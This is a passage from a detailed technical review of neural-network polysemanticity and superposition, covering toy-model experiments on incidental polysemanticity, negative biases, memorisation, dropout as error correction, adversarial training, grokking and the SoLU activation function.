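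The theory also assumes a single hidden layer and a fixed list of features, usually independent of one another. In a deep network, each layer computes new features from the previous layer's, and a feature's importance depends on how later layers use it, so the features and their importance can change during training. The assumption that each feature has a single direction is also doubtful in some cases. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities lie along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions.

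To show that a layer with polysemantic neurons is short of space, a researcher would have to show that it represents more features than it has dimensions, and that a later layer or another decoder could recover those features accurately enough. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers can't determine from neuron labels how many features there are or how their directions overlap.

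## Small-network experiments that change one training setting at a time

Researchers have trained small networks on synthetic features, changing one setting at a time, to find out how much the training process itself affects polysemanticity.

### Two features that start on the same neuron

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) shows how incidental polysemanticity arises. This is when features share a neuron even though there are enough neurons for each to have its own. A preliminary report by the same team, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the main experiment in detail.

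The network is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues without the biases, and with at least as many neurons as features. Every training input has exactly one feature on, at full strength. When feature i is on, the neurons' outputs are simply wᵢ, the list of that feature's weights, one for each neuron. Besides the usual squared error, the loss includes an L1 penalty on these outputs, which is their total size, ignoring signs, multiplied by a constant λ. Feature i's share of the loss is

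(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)² + λ‖wᵢ‖₁, where the sum covers every other feature j.

The first term is zero when the network reads the feature back at full strength. The second is zero when the feature doesn't cause a false reading of any other feature. The third shrinks as the weights shrink.

The first and third terms push each weight in opposite directions. Leaving out a constant factor, the first term makes a weight grow by (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) times its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, λ. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 on three neurons, and λ is 0.06. The squared length is 0.9, so the first term adds a tenth of each weight, or 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04. The penalty subtracts 0.06 from each, so the largest weight grows by 0.01 and the other two shrink by 0.01 and 0.02. The gap between the largest weight and the others keeps widening until the feature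 has a nonzero weight on only one neuron. This takes roughly 1/λ time, so doubling the penalty halves the time.

A feature usually ends up on the neuron where its random starting weight was largest. Two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, can start with their largest weights on the same neuron, and then the outcome depends on the signs of those weights.

If the signs are the same, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and training shrinks both weights. The push toward zero is stronger on the smaller weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, it is 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.128 on the larger and 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.256 on the smaller. The neuron usually stops representing the feature with the smaller weight, and another neuron represents it instead.

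If the signs are opposite, the neuron ends up outputting about 1 for dogs and −1 for airplanes. The final ReLU removes the false readings, as it does for opposite pairs in the toy model. The network recovers both features as well as if each had its own neuron, with the same L1 penalty. Moving one feature to a spare neuron would not reduce the loss, so training leaves both on the same neuron. Goodfire would presumably count this neuron as two clean poles.

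### How many neurons end up shared

If each of n features settles on one of m neurons at random, any given pair has a 1/m chance of landing on the same neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). Only the half with opposite signs should last, which leaves n(n − 1)/(4m). The team approximates this as n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

| Neurons (m), for 256 features | Pairs expected to start on the same neuron | Polysemantic neurons predicted |
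|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 31.9 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8.0 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

*Incidental polysemanticity* reports training runs with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell with increasing width as the formula predicts, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. The last row of the table is an extrapolation.

This simple formula works even for the narrowest network, where some neurons start with three or more features and some of those features have to move to other neurons. The reason may be that each neuron has room for one feature with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. If 256 features end up in 256 of the 512 places at random, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is 63.9. About 64 other neurons would have no feature, one for each shared neuron.

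Adding neurons is an inefficient way to reduce this kind of sharing, because doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of polysemantic ones. With 256 features, the layer needs more than 16,384 neurons before the predicted number of polysemantic neurons falls below one. In the toy model of superposition, by contrast, 256 dimensions are enough to give every feature its own dimension.

The formula is hard to apply to a large network because its prediction depends on the square of the number of features, n, and nobody knows n. For a layer with 10,000 neurons, the formula predicts 25 polysemantic neurons if there are 1,000 features and 2,500 if there are 10,000.

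The team suggests duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training for a few more steps, which would take less compute. They hope each copy would then take over one feature. In their toy model, each feature would presumably end up on one of the two copies at random, so the two features should separate about half the time, and the procedure might need several rounds.

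### What the penalty does to the neuron axes

A commenter on the report questioned whether the penalty was necessary. Opposite-signed features don't increase the network's loss with or without the penalty, so the commenter expected a network trained without it to be even more polysemantic, with every neuron responding to many features.

The team agreed that every neuron would then have some weight for every feature, but replied that little could be learned about neurons from this. The hidden layer has no activation function, so only the penalty gives it a privileged basis. Among features of the same length, the penalty is lowest for one that lies along a single axis. A weight of 1 on one neuron gives a total of 1, whereas weights of 0.5 on four neurons give a total of 2.

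In this experiment, the L1 penalty aligned features with neurons, and sometimes aligned two features with the same neuron. This does not show that adding such a penalty to an ordinary network would make its neurons more polysemantic. The team also notes that networks seldom use L1 penalties and usually get their privileged basis in other ways, such as from activation functions. It is an open question whether those align two features with the same neuron as often.

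More seriously, the same commenter pointed out that no training input contains two features. If dogs and airplanes could appear together, they would cancel out on the shared neuron, and the network would miss both. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared together often enough. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together, but agreed that somebody should measure the effect.

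If such errors prevent sharing, they probably have to do so early in training. Suppose a feature has lost all its weight on the other neurons and then gains a tiny weight of size ε on a spare neuron. The network uses the same weight to store the feature and to read it back, so the reading would improve only in proportion to ε², while the penalty would rise in proportion to ε. When ε is small enough, the increase in the penalty would exceed the improvement, so the new weight would shrink back to zero.

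Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. The type of noise should matter, because independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron is the same in all directions and so could not favour the neuron axes, while noise that randomly adds or subtracts a fixed amount on each neuron varies with direction and could. A September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues describes the mechanism as established in simplified settings and observed in trained models.

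### Equal losses, different neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) used a network closer to an ordinary one. Its neurons have ReLUs, and its inputs usually contain several features at once. A fixed random matrix first mixes 512 features into 64 numbers. These go into a layer of 1,024 neurons, and a final linear step has to recover all 512 features. Each feature is on in one input out of 64, so an input contains eight features on average. There are twice as many neurons as features, but the features overlap in the 64 numbers, so they interfere with each other in the neurons' inputs.

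To score a neuron, Jermyn and his co-authors turned on each feature alone at full strength and recorded the neuron's output. The score is the highest output divided by the sum of all the outputs. A neuron that outputs 1 for one feature and 0.1 for another scores 1/1.1 = 0.91. They counted a neuron as monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999.

They then trained several copies of the network, changing only the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. With low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the 512 features. With the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Yet all the copies reached almost exactly the same loss.

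A network's loss therefore does not determine how polysemantic its neurons are. Two networks can perform equally well on the same data even though one is far easier to interpret neuron by neuron. Polysemanticity can also fall without hurting performance, unlike in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, where the networks with only monosemantic neurons represented fewer features.

When the network had to output the absolute value of each feature, however, the more monosemantic networks had lower losses. Both results come from tasks where the correct output is a list of the features or something very close to it, so one neuron per feature is a natural solution. The best solution for a language model, which has to predict the next word, may not match neurons to features as neatly.

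### Starting from a negative bias

The monosemantic neurons in these networks had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic neurons had positive ones. A negative bias works as a threshold. When only one neuron represented a feature, that neuron stayed off until the feature's strength reached about 0.4, because a weaker signal was probably interference from other features. When features were four times rarer, there was less interference, and the threshold fell to about 0.3. A second neuron for the same feature switched on at a higher strength and made the output more accurate for strong signals.

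To test whether negative biases lead to monosemantic neurons, Jermyn and colleagues started the biases at around −1. At the start of training, the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs is typically only about 0.125, so a bias of −1 turns every neuron off. Training stalls because a neuron that is always off has no effect on the loss. They therefore added weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly pulled the biases towards zero until neurons began to switch on. They removed the decay for the second half of training so that it would not affect the final solution.

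With this change, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their losses were about the same as before. The method also worked with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, but only when the biases started close to −1. It was less reliable on the absolute-value task, where it also needed a high learning rate or slower decay. Jermyn and colleagues think this task takes longer to learn, so the biases decayed too far before the neurons could specialize in single features.

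Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons, about as many as the layer had inputs: 33 for 32 inputs, 65 for 64, and about 130 for 128. These neurons respond to nearly everything, and together they added roughly 9% to 16% of each feature's strength to its output. This slightly raises the output for weak signals, most of which the monosemantic neurons do not respond to. Removing the polysemantic neurons would therefore probably make the network a little less accurate.

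An L1 penalty on the neurons' outputs made the networks more monosemantic too. The best network trained with this penalty was about as monosemantic as one that started with negative biases, but its loss was higher. If the penalty was too weak, more neurons stayed polysemantic, and if it was too strong, the network performed worse.

This result is compatible with Lecomte and colleagues' finding that an L1 penalty led to shared neurons. In both experiments, the penalty reduces the number of neurons that respond to each feature. In Lecomte and colleagues' network, two features can share a neuron without causing errors, because neurons can output negative numbers and the features never appear together. The ReLU neurons here cannot use their sign to tell two features apart, and a typical input contains eight features, so sharing causes errors that training can reduce.

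### Longer training, wider layers and more crowded inputs

In real data, some features are far more common than others. Jermyn and colleagues imitated this by making the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i^1.1, which made the first of the 512 features about 950 times as common as the last. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off. They attributed this to the network still learning the rarest features, each of which added monosemantic neurons but hardly changed the loss.

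If a researcher compares two training regimes by stopping training as soon as each network's loss levels off, one network may have more polysemantic neurons only because it has learned fewer of the rare features. The two networks should have the same amount of training as well as the same loss.

Wider layers also had more monosemantic neurons. The loss fell as the width increased to 512 neurons, one for each feature. Beyond that, the loss hardly improved, and extra neurons mainly increased the number of monosemantic ones. But the share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at about one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the widest networks needed more training.

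Whether monosemantic neurons hurt performance also depended on width. With 256 to 512 neurons, networks that started with negative biases had slightly higher losses than those that started with biases around zero, but with more than 512 neurons, their losses were slightly lower.

Each extra neuron needs 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so going from 512 neurons to 1,024 adds about 295,000 weights but improves the loss very little. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that a narrower, fully connected layer performed better with the same computation.

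Making features more common had the opposite effect. The number of monosemantic neurons began to fall at about 16 features per input, and almost none were left at about 128. By contrast, in the hidden-layer experiments of Elhage and colleagues, rarer features led to more polysemantic neurons.

Elhage and colleagues' network had too few neurons for its features. Jermyn and colleagues' network had plenty of neurons but received only 64 numbers, which could not distinguish 128 features that were on at once. A language model could have both problems, so we can't predict from these small networks whether training it on data with more features per passage would make its neurons more or less polysemantic.

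### Changing how the loss counts errors

Changing the loss also changes what training produces. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in which a network with 50 ReLU neurons had to compute ReLU(f) for each of 100 features. With squared error as the loss, the network computed half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100, though less accurately. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features.

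The fourth power favours sharing because it makes one large error much worse than several small ones. For example, suppressing one feature entirely might give a single error of 1, while weakening ten features gives ten errors of 0.4. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.6, so dropping one feature is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.256, so weakening ten is better.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested whether the shared neurons carried the features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity to the neurons serving another feature, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Other exponents between 2.5 and 8 also spread the errors evenly over the features, with little variation across ten random starts.

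An earlier experiment on almost the same task included an unintended second change. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that a network with 50 neurons achieved a lower loss than one that computed 50 of the 100 features perfectly and dropped the rest, and concluded that the neurons were computing more than 50 functions. But their network also had a connection that bypassed the neurons, and Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that this connection had in effect added a linear mixture of the features to the task. Without the mixture, the advantage disappeared, so the lower loss was not enough to show that the neurons were shared. Bhagat and colleagues' results come from single training runs, and they have not fully explained what the network does.

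### Memorised examples in place of features

All the experiments so far gave the network as much data as it needed. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model of superposition on limited datasets. They used 10,000 features, each active in one input out of 1,000, and a two-dimensional hidden layer so that they could plot the results.

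With a small dataset, the network memorised the training examples. It arranged them at the corners of a regular polygon, with five examples forming a pentagon, six a hexagon, and so on, while the feature directions looked randomly scattered. With more than about 5,000 examples, the network instead represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely dropped the rest. At dataset sizes in between, neither pattern was clear, and performance on new data got worse before it got better, which is known as double descent.

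Henighan and colleagues suggested two possible reasons for the switch. The network may run out of room to store examples, because weight decay limits how large its weights can grow. Or it may need training examples that contain each feature several times, in different combinations, before it can separate the features. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, a typical feature appears only about once, together with about ten others, so the network cannot separate the parts of the example that belong to each feature.

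Jermyn tested both ideas in a comment published with the paper. Changing the strength of weight decay did not change the dataset size at which networks switched to learning general features. Changing how often the features appeared did, and the switch came once the dataset contained each feature about ten times. For a feature that appears once in 1,000 examples, that means about 10,000 examples, which is between the 5,000 that Henighan and colleagues observed and the 20,000 that Jermyn found when he repeated their experiment. Neither side could explain the difference between those two results. This ten-occurrence rule fitted less well in networks with more hidden dimensions.

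Weight decay did affect the results at intermediate dataset sizes, where double descent was strongest when the decay was weak. Changing weight decay at one of these sizes could therefore have a large effect that would be absent with more data.

The hidden layer in these experiments has no activation function, so the results concern directions, not neurons. But memorisation could also make neurons look polysemantic. A neuron that had learned to detect one training photograph of a dog beside a red bus would respond somewhat to other dogs and other buses, and anyone who tested it on general features would record two unrelated ones. Marius Hobbhahn, who also repeated the experiment, still found double descent when he added an activation function (ReLU) to the hidden layer.

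A network can memorise duplicated examples even when the dataset is large. In another test, Jermyn used 30,000 examples, enough for the network to learn general features, and repeated one of them. Two or three copies made no difference. With five copies, the network stored the repeated example alongside four general features and dropped the fifth feature. Language models learn from text in which some passages appear many times and some features are rare, so they might contain both memorised examples and general features. Henighan and colleagues leave open whether their account of memorisation applies to real models.

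## Training with dropout, with adversarial examples and for longer

Dropout sets random neurons in a layer to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Adversarial training trains the network on inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to make it fail. When training continues for a long time, a network that had only memorised its training examples sometimes suddenly starts to get new ones right, which is called grokking.

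Bereska and colleagues tested how dropout, adversarial training and longer training change the number of effective features, their entropy-based count of the features a layer uses. This count describes a whole layer, so it can't show directly whether any neuron became more or less polysemantic. They describe their results on dropout and grokking (delayed generalization during long training) as preliminary.

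### Why dropout should spread features over many neurons

If dropout removes half the neurons at each step, a feature represented by a single neuron is missing half the time, while a feature represented by each of three neurons disappears completely only 12.5% of the time. Dropout therefore favors networks that store features redundantly.

Redundancy alone doesn't make neurons polysemantic, because several neurons could each be reserved for the same feature. But copying takes up a lot of neurons. Suppose a layer has two features with strengths a and b, neither of which is ever zero. Protecting both against the loss of any one neuron takes four neurons if the layer copies them, but only three if the neurons output a, b and a + b. The third neuron is then polysemantic, because it responds to both features. When dropout removes the first neuron, a later layer can still recover a by subtracting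 b from a + b.

This is a simple error-correcting code, the kind of scheme engineers use to protect messages on a noisy line. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that dropout favours such codes. Let C be the amount of information a layer could carry without dropout, D the fraction of neurons that dropout removes, and N the number of dropout layers in a row. The information that gets through is roughly

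C(1 − D)^N without error correction, and

C(1 − D) with it.

With D = 0.2 and five dropout layers, a network without error correction keeps about 33% of its capacity, because it loses a fifth of what remains at every layer. A network with error correction keeps 80%, because it repairs the damage before passing the information on.

Marshall and Kirchner prove the second formula for one dropout layer whose neurons are independent and output very precise numbers. The proof sets a limit on what a code could achieve, but it doesn't show that training will find a code that reaches the limit, or how many features each neuron would respond to. They also trained a very deep network to preserve its input despite dropout, and found that the information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer, so training can find some form of error correction in at least one setting.

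Marshall and Kirchner's main experiments used an image autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them. They trained it at several dropout rates and measured how much a layer's activity varied along each of a set of perpendicular directions, ranked from most variation to least. At higher dropout rates, the variation generally fell off faster, so fewer directions accounted for most of it. They take this as a sign of redundancy.

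How fast the amounts of variation fall is weak evidence about polysemanticity, though. Rotating all of a layer's activity would change which features each neuron responds to but leave those amounts the same. A fast fall could also mean that the layer represents fewer features, with or without spare copies.

A more direct test of redundancy is to delete neurons from a trained network until its answer changes. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (*Polysemantic Dropout*, 2025) did this with two medical language models, deleting more and more neurons from among the most active in a layer. They expected the models to tolerate more deletions on questions from their own speciality. They used this difference to detect questions from outside the speciality, and did so more accurately than their baseline methods. But they did not compare models trained with and without dropout, so their results don't show whether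 dropout causes the redundancy.

### How dropout can reduce features and still mix them

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition, although one might expect it to do the reverse if it spreads features over more neurons. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons on the three odd-or-even tasks they had used to test their measure, with dropout rates from 0 to 90%.

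As the dropout rate increased, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. It fell sharply in narrow networks and less in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that redundant copies use up capacity, so the network loses its less essential features. A wide layer has more room for copies and loses fewer features.

This is compatible with Marshall and Kirchner's argument, because a layer can represent fewer features while each neuron responds to more of them. If a layer has N neurons and M features, and each feature uses r neurons, the average number of features per neuron is

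Mr/N.

Suppose a layer has six neurons. Without dropout, it represents six features on one neuron each, so the average number of features per neuron is 6 × 1/6 = 1. With dropout, it represents only three features but spreads each over four neurons, so the average is 3 × 4/6 = 2. The neurons have become polysemantic even though the layer represents half as many features. An SAE would count each of the three features once, however many neurons the feature is spread over, because the SAE identifies directions in the layer's activity.

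Whether neurons become more polysemantic depends on how much r rises. If M halves and r doubles, neurons respond to as many features as before, but if r rises by less, they respond to fewer. The drop in effective features suggests that M fell, but Bereska and colleagues did not measure r, and Marshall and Kirchner's theory doesn't predict its size, so it is still unclear whether dropout made the neurons in these networks more polysemantic.

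The networks also became less accurate as dropout increased, so some of the fall may have come from losing features they needed rather than from redundancy. At a dropout rate of 90%, a layer of 16 neurons has on average fewer than two working at each training step, which is hardly enough to learn three tasks.

These tasks would make it easy to test how dropout changes the neurons. A researcher could flip the bits for each task in turn, record which neurons respond, and see whether the average neuron responds to more tasks when the network is trained with dropout than without it.

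### Why superposition might make a network easy to fool

The usual way to create adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). In its common form, PGD changes each pixel by a small step in whichever direction increases the network's loss, and repeats this many times. It keeps each pixel within a set distance ε of its original value. If 0 is black, 1 is white and ε is 0.1, a pixel that starts at 0.5 can end up anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

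Such an attack can exploit superposition. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.03, and each of them changes by 0.01. If the changes have random signs, their effects mostly cancel, and the reading of the target typically moves by about 0.01. If an attacker chooses every sign so that the effects add up, the reading moves by 0.3.

In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. If superposition causes the vulnerability, a network trained on adversarial examples should learn to use less superposition. Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training to reduce superposition, but gave it up because of the extra cost and complexity.

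Later experiments support the first half of this reasoning. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), a small network with as many dimensions as features resisted all 1,000 attacks at every perturbation size (ε) tested. Any change to the input big enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. When features were added without adding dimensions, accuracy under attack fell steadily.

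Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. These models represented fewer features per dimension than models trained ordinarily. In one pair of models they examined closely, adversarial training roughly halved the average overlap between features.

A model's vulnerability to adversarial attack seems to depend on how its features are arranged as well as on how much superposition it has. Models became temporarily harder to attack when their features settled into opposite pairs, and adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

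### Which features the toy models give up

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy model to find out which features disappear under adversarial training. With ordinary synthetic data, adversarially trained models dropped more features than standard ones at all four sparsity levels. Elimadi then made 30 of the 100 features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time, while standard models kept all 100 features at the two highest levels of sparsity.

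Elimadi concludes that adversarial training makes a network stop representing its non-robust features, which an attacker can easily disrupt, and that superposition falls because fewer features remain. The experiment shows that this can happen, but its settings made it very likely. The size of the attack was 10% of the average size of an input, and the strong features accounted for most of that average. When features were absent 90% of the time, the attack could change an input by roughly 0.9, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. The attack was more than strong enough to erase or fake a weak feature, so there was little benefit in representing one.

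If real networks behave this way, adversarial training could make their neurons less polysemantic, but only by removing features that help on ordinary inputs. Elimadi does not settle whether adversarial training makes real networks easier to interpret.

### Effective features can rise or fall

Bereska and colleagues tested adversarial training on real pictures. They trained MLPs and convolutional networks (CNNs) on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). They varied the strength of the attack, the width of the networks and, for the smaller networks, the number of classes. For each layer, they trained an SAE and compared the number of effective features after adversarial training with the number after ordinary training.

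Whether adversarial training increased or decreased the number of effective features depended on the task. With two classes, the number rose to as much as twice the baseline, while with ten it fell by up to 60%, particularly in early layers. With three classes, weak adversarial training (ε = 0.1) increased the number and strong training (ε = 0.3) reduced it below the baseline.

To compare these results, Bereska and colleagues calculated a slope for each network, which is the change in effective features per unit of ε, divided by the baseline count. If a layer goes from 100 effective features to 130 as ε goes from 0 to 0.3, the count rises by 30% of the baseline, so the slope is 0.3/0.3 = 1. A negative slope means adversarial training reduced the count. The table shows how the slope changed with task difficulty and network width.

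| What changed | Networks | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes, per step from 2 to 3 to 5 to 10 | MLPs and CNNs | −0.745 ± 0.122 |
| Width, per unit of its logarithm | MLPs and CNNs with one hidden layer, MNIST | +0.220 ± 0.037 |
| Width, per unit of its logarithm | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +31.0 ± 2.0 |

Going from two classes to ten takes three steps and lowers the slope by about 2.2, which makes a difference of about 67% of the baseline at ε = 0.3. Widening an MLP from 8 neurons to 512 raises the slope by about 0.9 if the logarithm is natural, which makes a difference of 27% of the baseline at the same ε. The narrowest networks lost features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes.

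The ResNet-18 figure looks very large mainly because attacks on colour photographs use much smaller perturbations. The PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 took ten steps of 2/255, which add up to only 0.08. At an ε of 8/255, a common choice for this dataset, a slope of 80 (about the highest in the study) would mean an increase of roughly 250%. The figure is also based on only four widths.

In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half their effective features, and the last layers gained up to three times as many as they had started with. At a quarter of the normal width, the gain in the last layers disappeared. The slope for a whole network is an average that gives more weight to layers with more parameters, and the last layers of ResNet-18 have the most. A strongly positive average can therefore hide a large loss in the early layers.

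According to Bereska and colleagues, a network with plenty of capacity for its task can add features that help it resist attacks, but a network short of capacity has to drop some features. They did not directly test what the added features do, so the idea that they are defensive is a guess.

Some of the results also remain unexplained. Some MLPs had fewer effective features with two classes than with three, contrary to the general pattern. The first layer lost the most features in MLPs, but the second layer did in CNNs. With three classes, the number of features rose and then fell, so a single slope describes it poorly. The slopes also combine measurements of the same networks on clean and adversarial inputs. These measurements aren't independent, so the reported errors may be too small.

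### Whether more features means more superposition

The number of effective features in a layer can increase without an increase in superposition. If a layer with 512 neurons goes from 100 effective features to 200, it still has fewer features than neurons, so by Bereska and colleagues' definition there is no superposition before or after. Their results for adversarial training are ratios to the baseline, which don't show whether a layer has more effective features than neurons.

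The results therefore refute the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features, but attacks may still exploit interference between features. A wide network might add features and also arrange them to interfere less. Testing this would require measuring the overlap between features as well as their number. Bereska and colleagues say they have not established how superposition and robustness affect each other.

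Gorton and Lewis reached a different conclusion about ResNet-18, that more robust networks have less superposition. They took networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against adversarial attacks of different sizes, and trained SAEs on them that could use only 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries at a time. The SAEs reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis argue that an SAE should be less accurate when more features overlap, and say that they can't think of another explanation for the result.

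If adversarial training makes a layer's neurons more redundant, so that many rise and fall together, a few dictionary entries can reconstruct the layer's activity well even if the overlap between distinct features hasn't changed.

The two studies might also both be right. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a network of the same size has less spare capacity on ImageNet, where Bereska and colleagues' account would predict a reduction. But the studies also used different measures, so researchers would need to test this explanation by applying both measures to the same networks.

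### What the neurons of a robust network detect

In an earlier study, *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) examined individual neurons but did not measure how many features each responds to. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with PGD at an ε of 8/255, then automatically labelled the neurons in the last block of layers. To do this, they showed each network a varied set of images and used CLIP to find the word that best matched each neuron's outputs. They counted a neuron as uninterpretable if even its best match was poor.

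| Label | Neurons after standard training | Neurons after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 2 | 30 |
| Dog | 15 | 1 |
| Car | 11 | 3 |
| Cat | 10 | 3 |

The adversarially trained network had many more colour neurons than the standard network and far fewer neurons that detected the categories it had to recognise. Khan and colleagues think this is because recognising objects and their parts often depends on fine patterns, which an attack can easily disrupt, while a small change to each pixel hardly affects the overall colour. They suggest that the loss of object detectors may partly explain why the network was less accurate on ordinary pictures (83.4%, compared with 94.3% for the standard network). Under attack, it was right 50% of the time, while the standard network was almost never right.

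These counts don't show which network had more polysemantic neurons. Each neuron gets only one label, so a neuron that responded to both dogs and lorries would count as a dog neuron if "dog" was the better match. A neuron labelled "red" might be monosemantic and respond to everything red, or polysemantic and respond only to fire engines and strawberries.

The counts provide a possible explanation of how a layer could gain effective features while losing object detectors. Fifteen dog neurons that respond to nearly the same pictures might add only one or two directions to an SAE's dictionary. If adversarial training replaced most of them with neurons for different colours and patterns, the layer would use more directions. Khan and colleagues found a wider range of concept types in the robust network, and Bereska and colleagues found more effective features in the last layers of their own ResNet-18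 on the same dataset. Nobody has yet checked whether the wider range of concept types explains the increase in effective features.

Researchers often say that robust networks are easier to interpret. Bereska and colleagues point out that having fewer features can't fully explain this, since the number of features sometimes rises. They also note that, conversely, training methods meant to make a network more interpretable have made it more robust.

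### What changes as training goes on

Khan and colleagues also followed neurons through ordinary training, in a ResNet-18 learning to recognise 365 kinds of scene. After one pass through the training data, nearly all the neurons in the last block detected lines, patterns or textures. Labels for objects and scenes appeared later. The neurons spread out over different concepts fairly early, and then mostly kept those concepts. Two neurons the researchers tracked kept the same labels from about the tenth pass to the fortieth.

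A neuron could gain or lose a second meaning while its label stays the same, because the method keeps only the best match. In Jermyn and colleagues' small networks, where the features were known, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising long after the loss had levelled off.

Grokking involves a more sudden change. Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 53, so 50 + 10 gives 7, the remainder after dividing 60 by 53. The network was trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs of numbers. It could memorise the answers for those pairs, but to get the rest right it had to learn something about addition.

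The number of effective features dropped sharply when the network began to answer unseen pairs correctly. Bereska and colleagues argue that this happened because a memorising network needs many overlapping features to store separate answers, and learning the rule lets it replace them with a more compact representation. This explanation fits Henighan and colleagues' finding that a toy model stored individual examples when trained on little data and general features when trained on more.

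The number of effective features had a correlation of 0.91 over the course of training with another measure of the network's complexity, the local learning coefficient, which estimates how tightly the data constrain the network's weights. This is weaker evidence of a link than it may seem, because any two quantities that both decline during training will be correlated. The count of effective features showed when the change happened, whereas the local learning coefficient declined smoothly.

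The experiment doesn't establish that the neurons became less polysemantic when the network grokked. After grokking, a neuron might respond to every pair whose sum falls on one of several evenly spaced values. Its top-activating examples would all fit one rule, but they would look like an arbitrary mix of sums to anyone who hadn't noticed the spacing. Alternatively, the network might spread a few general features over all 48 neurons, so that the layer had fewer features but each neuron responded to most of them.

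The result also comes from a single training run, on a task far simpler than recognising pictures or predicting text. Weight decay kept acting on the network throughout, so the effect of generalising can't be separated from the effect of training for longer. It would help to train a second network for just as long on too few pairs to learn the rule. If its number of effective features also fell, generalisation couldn't be the only cause.

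## Activation functions and sparsity imposed during training

Some researchers have tried to make neurons specialise by changing the activation function so that neurons compete, forcing most of the weights to zero, or penalising the network for having many neurons active at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists sparse training among "interpretability-by-design" methods, which aim for a network that people can interpret without adding an SAE afterwards.

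### Making neurons compete

Most activation functions treat each neuron separately. GELU, a common choice in language models, roughly multiplies a neuron's total u by sigmoid(1.7u), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that depends on the whole layer, which they called SoLU:

SoLU(u) = u × softmax(u)

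softmax(u)ᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here u is the list of totals for all the neurons in the layer. The softmax values add up to 1, so when one neuron's share rises, the others' shares fall. The table shows the effect on a layer with four neurons.

| Totals | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A feature that lies along one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. Elhage and her co-workers thought this would make features more likely to line up with neurons during training.

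SoLU on its own seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs, after the SoLU. With this addition, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training slowed by less than 1%.

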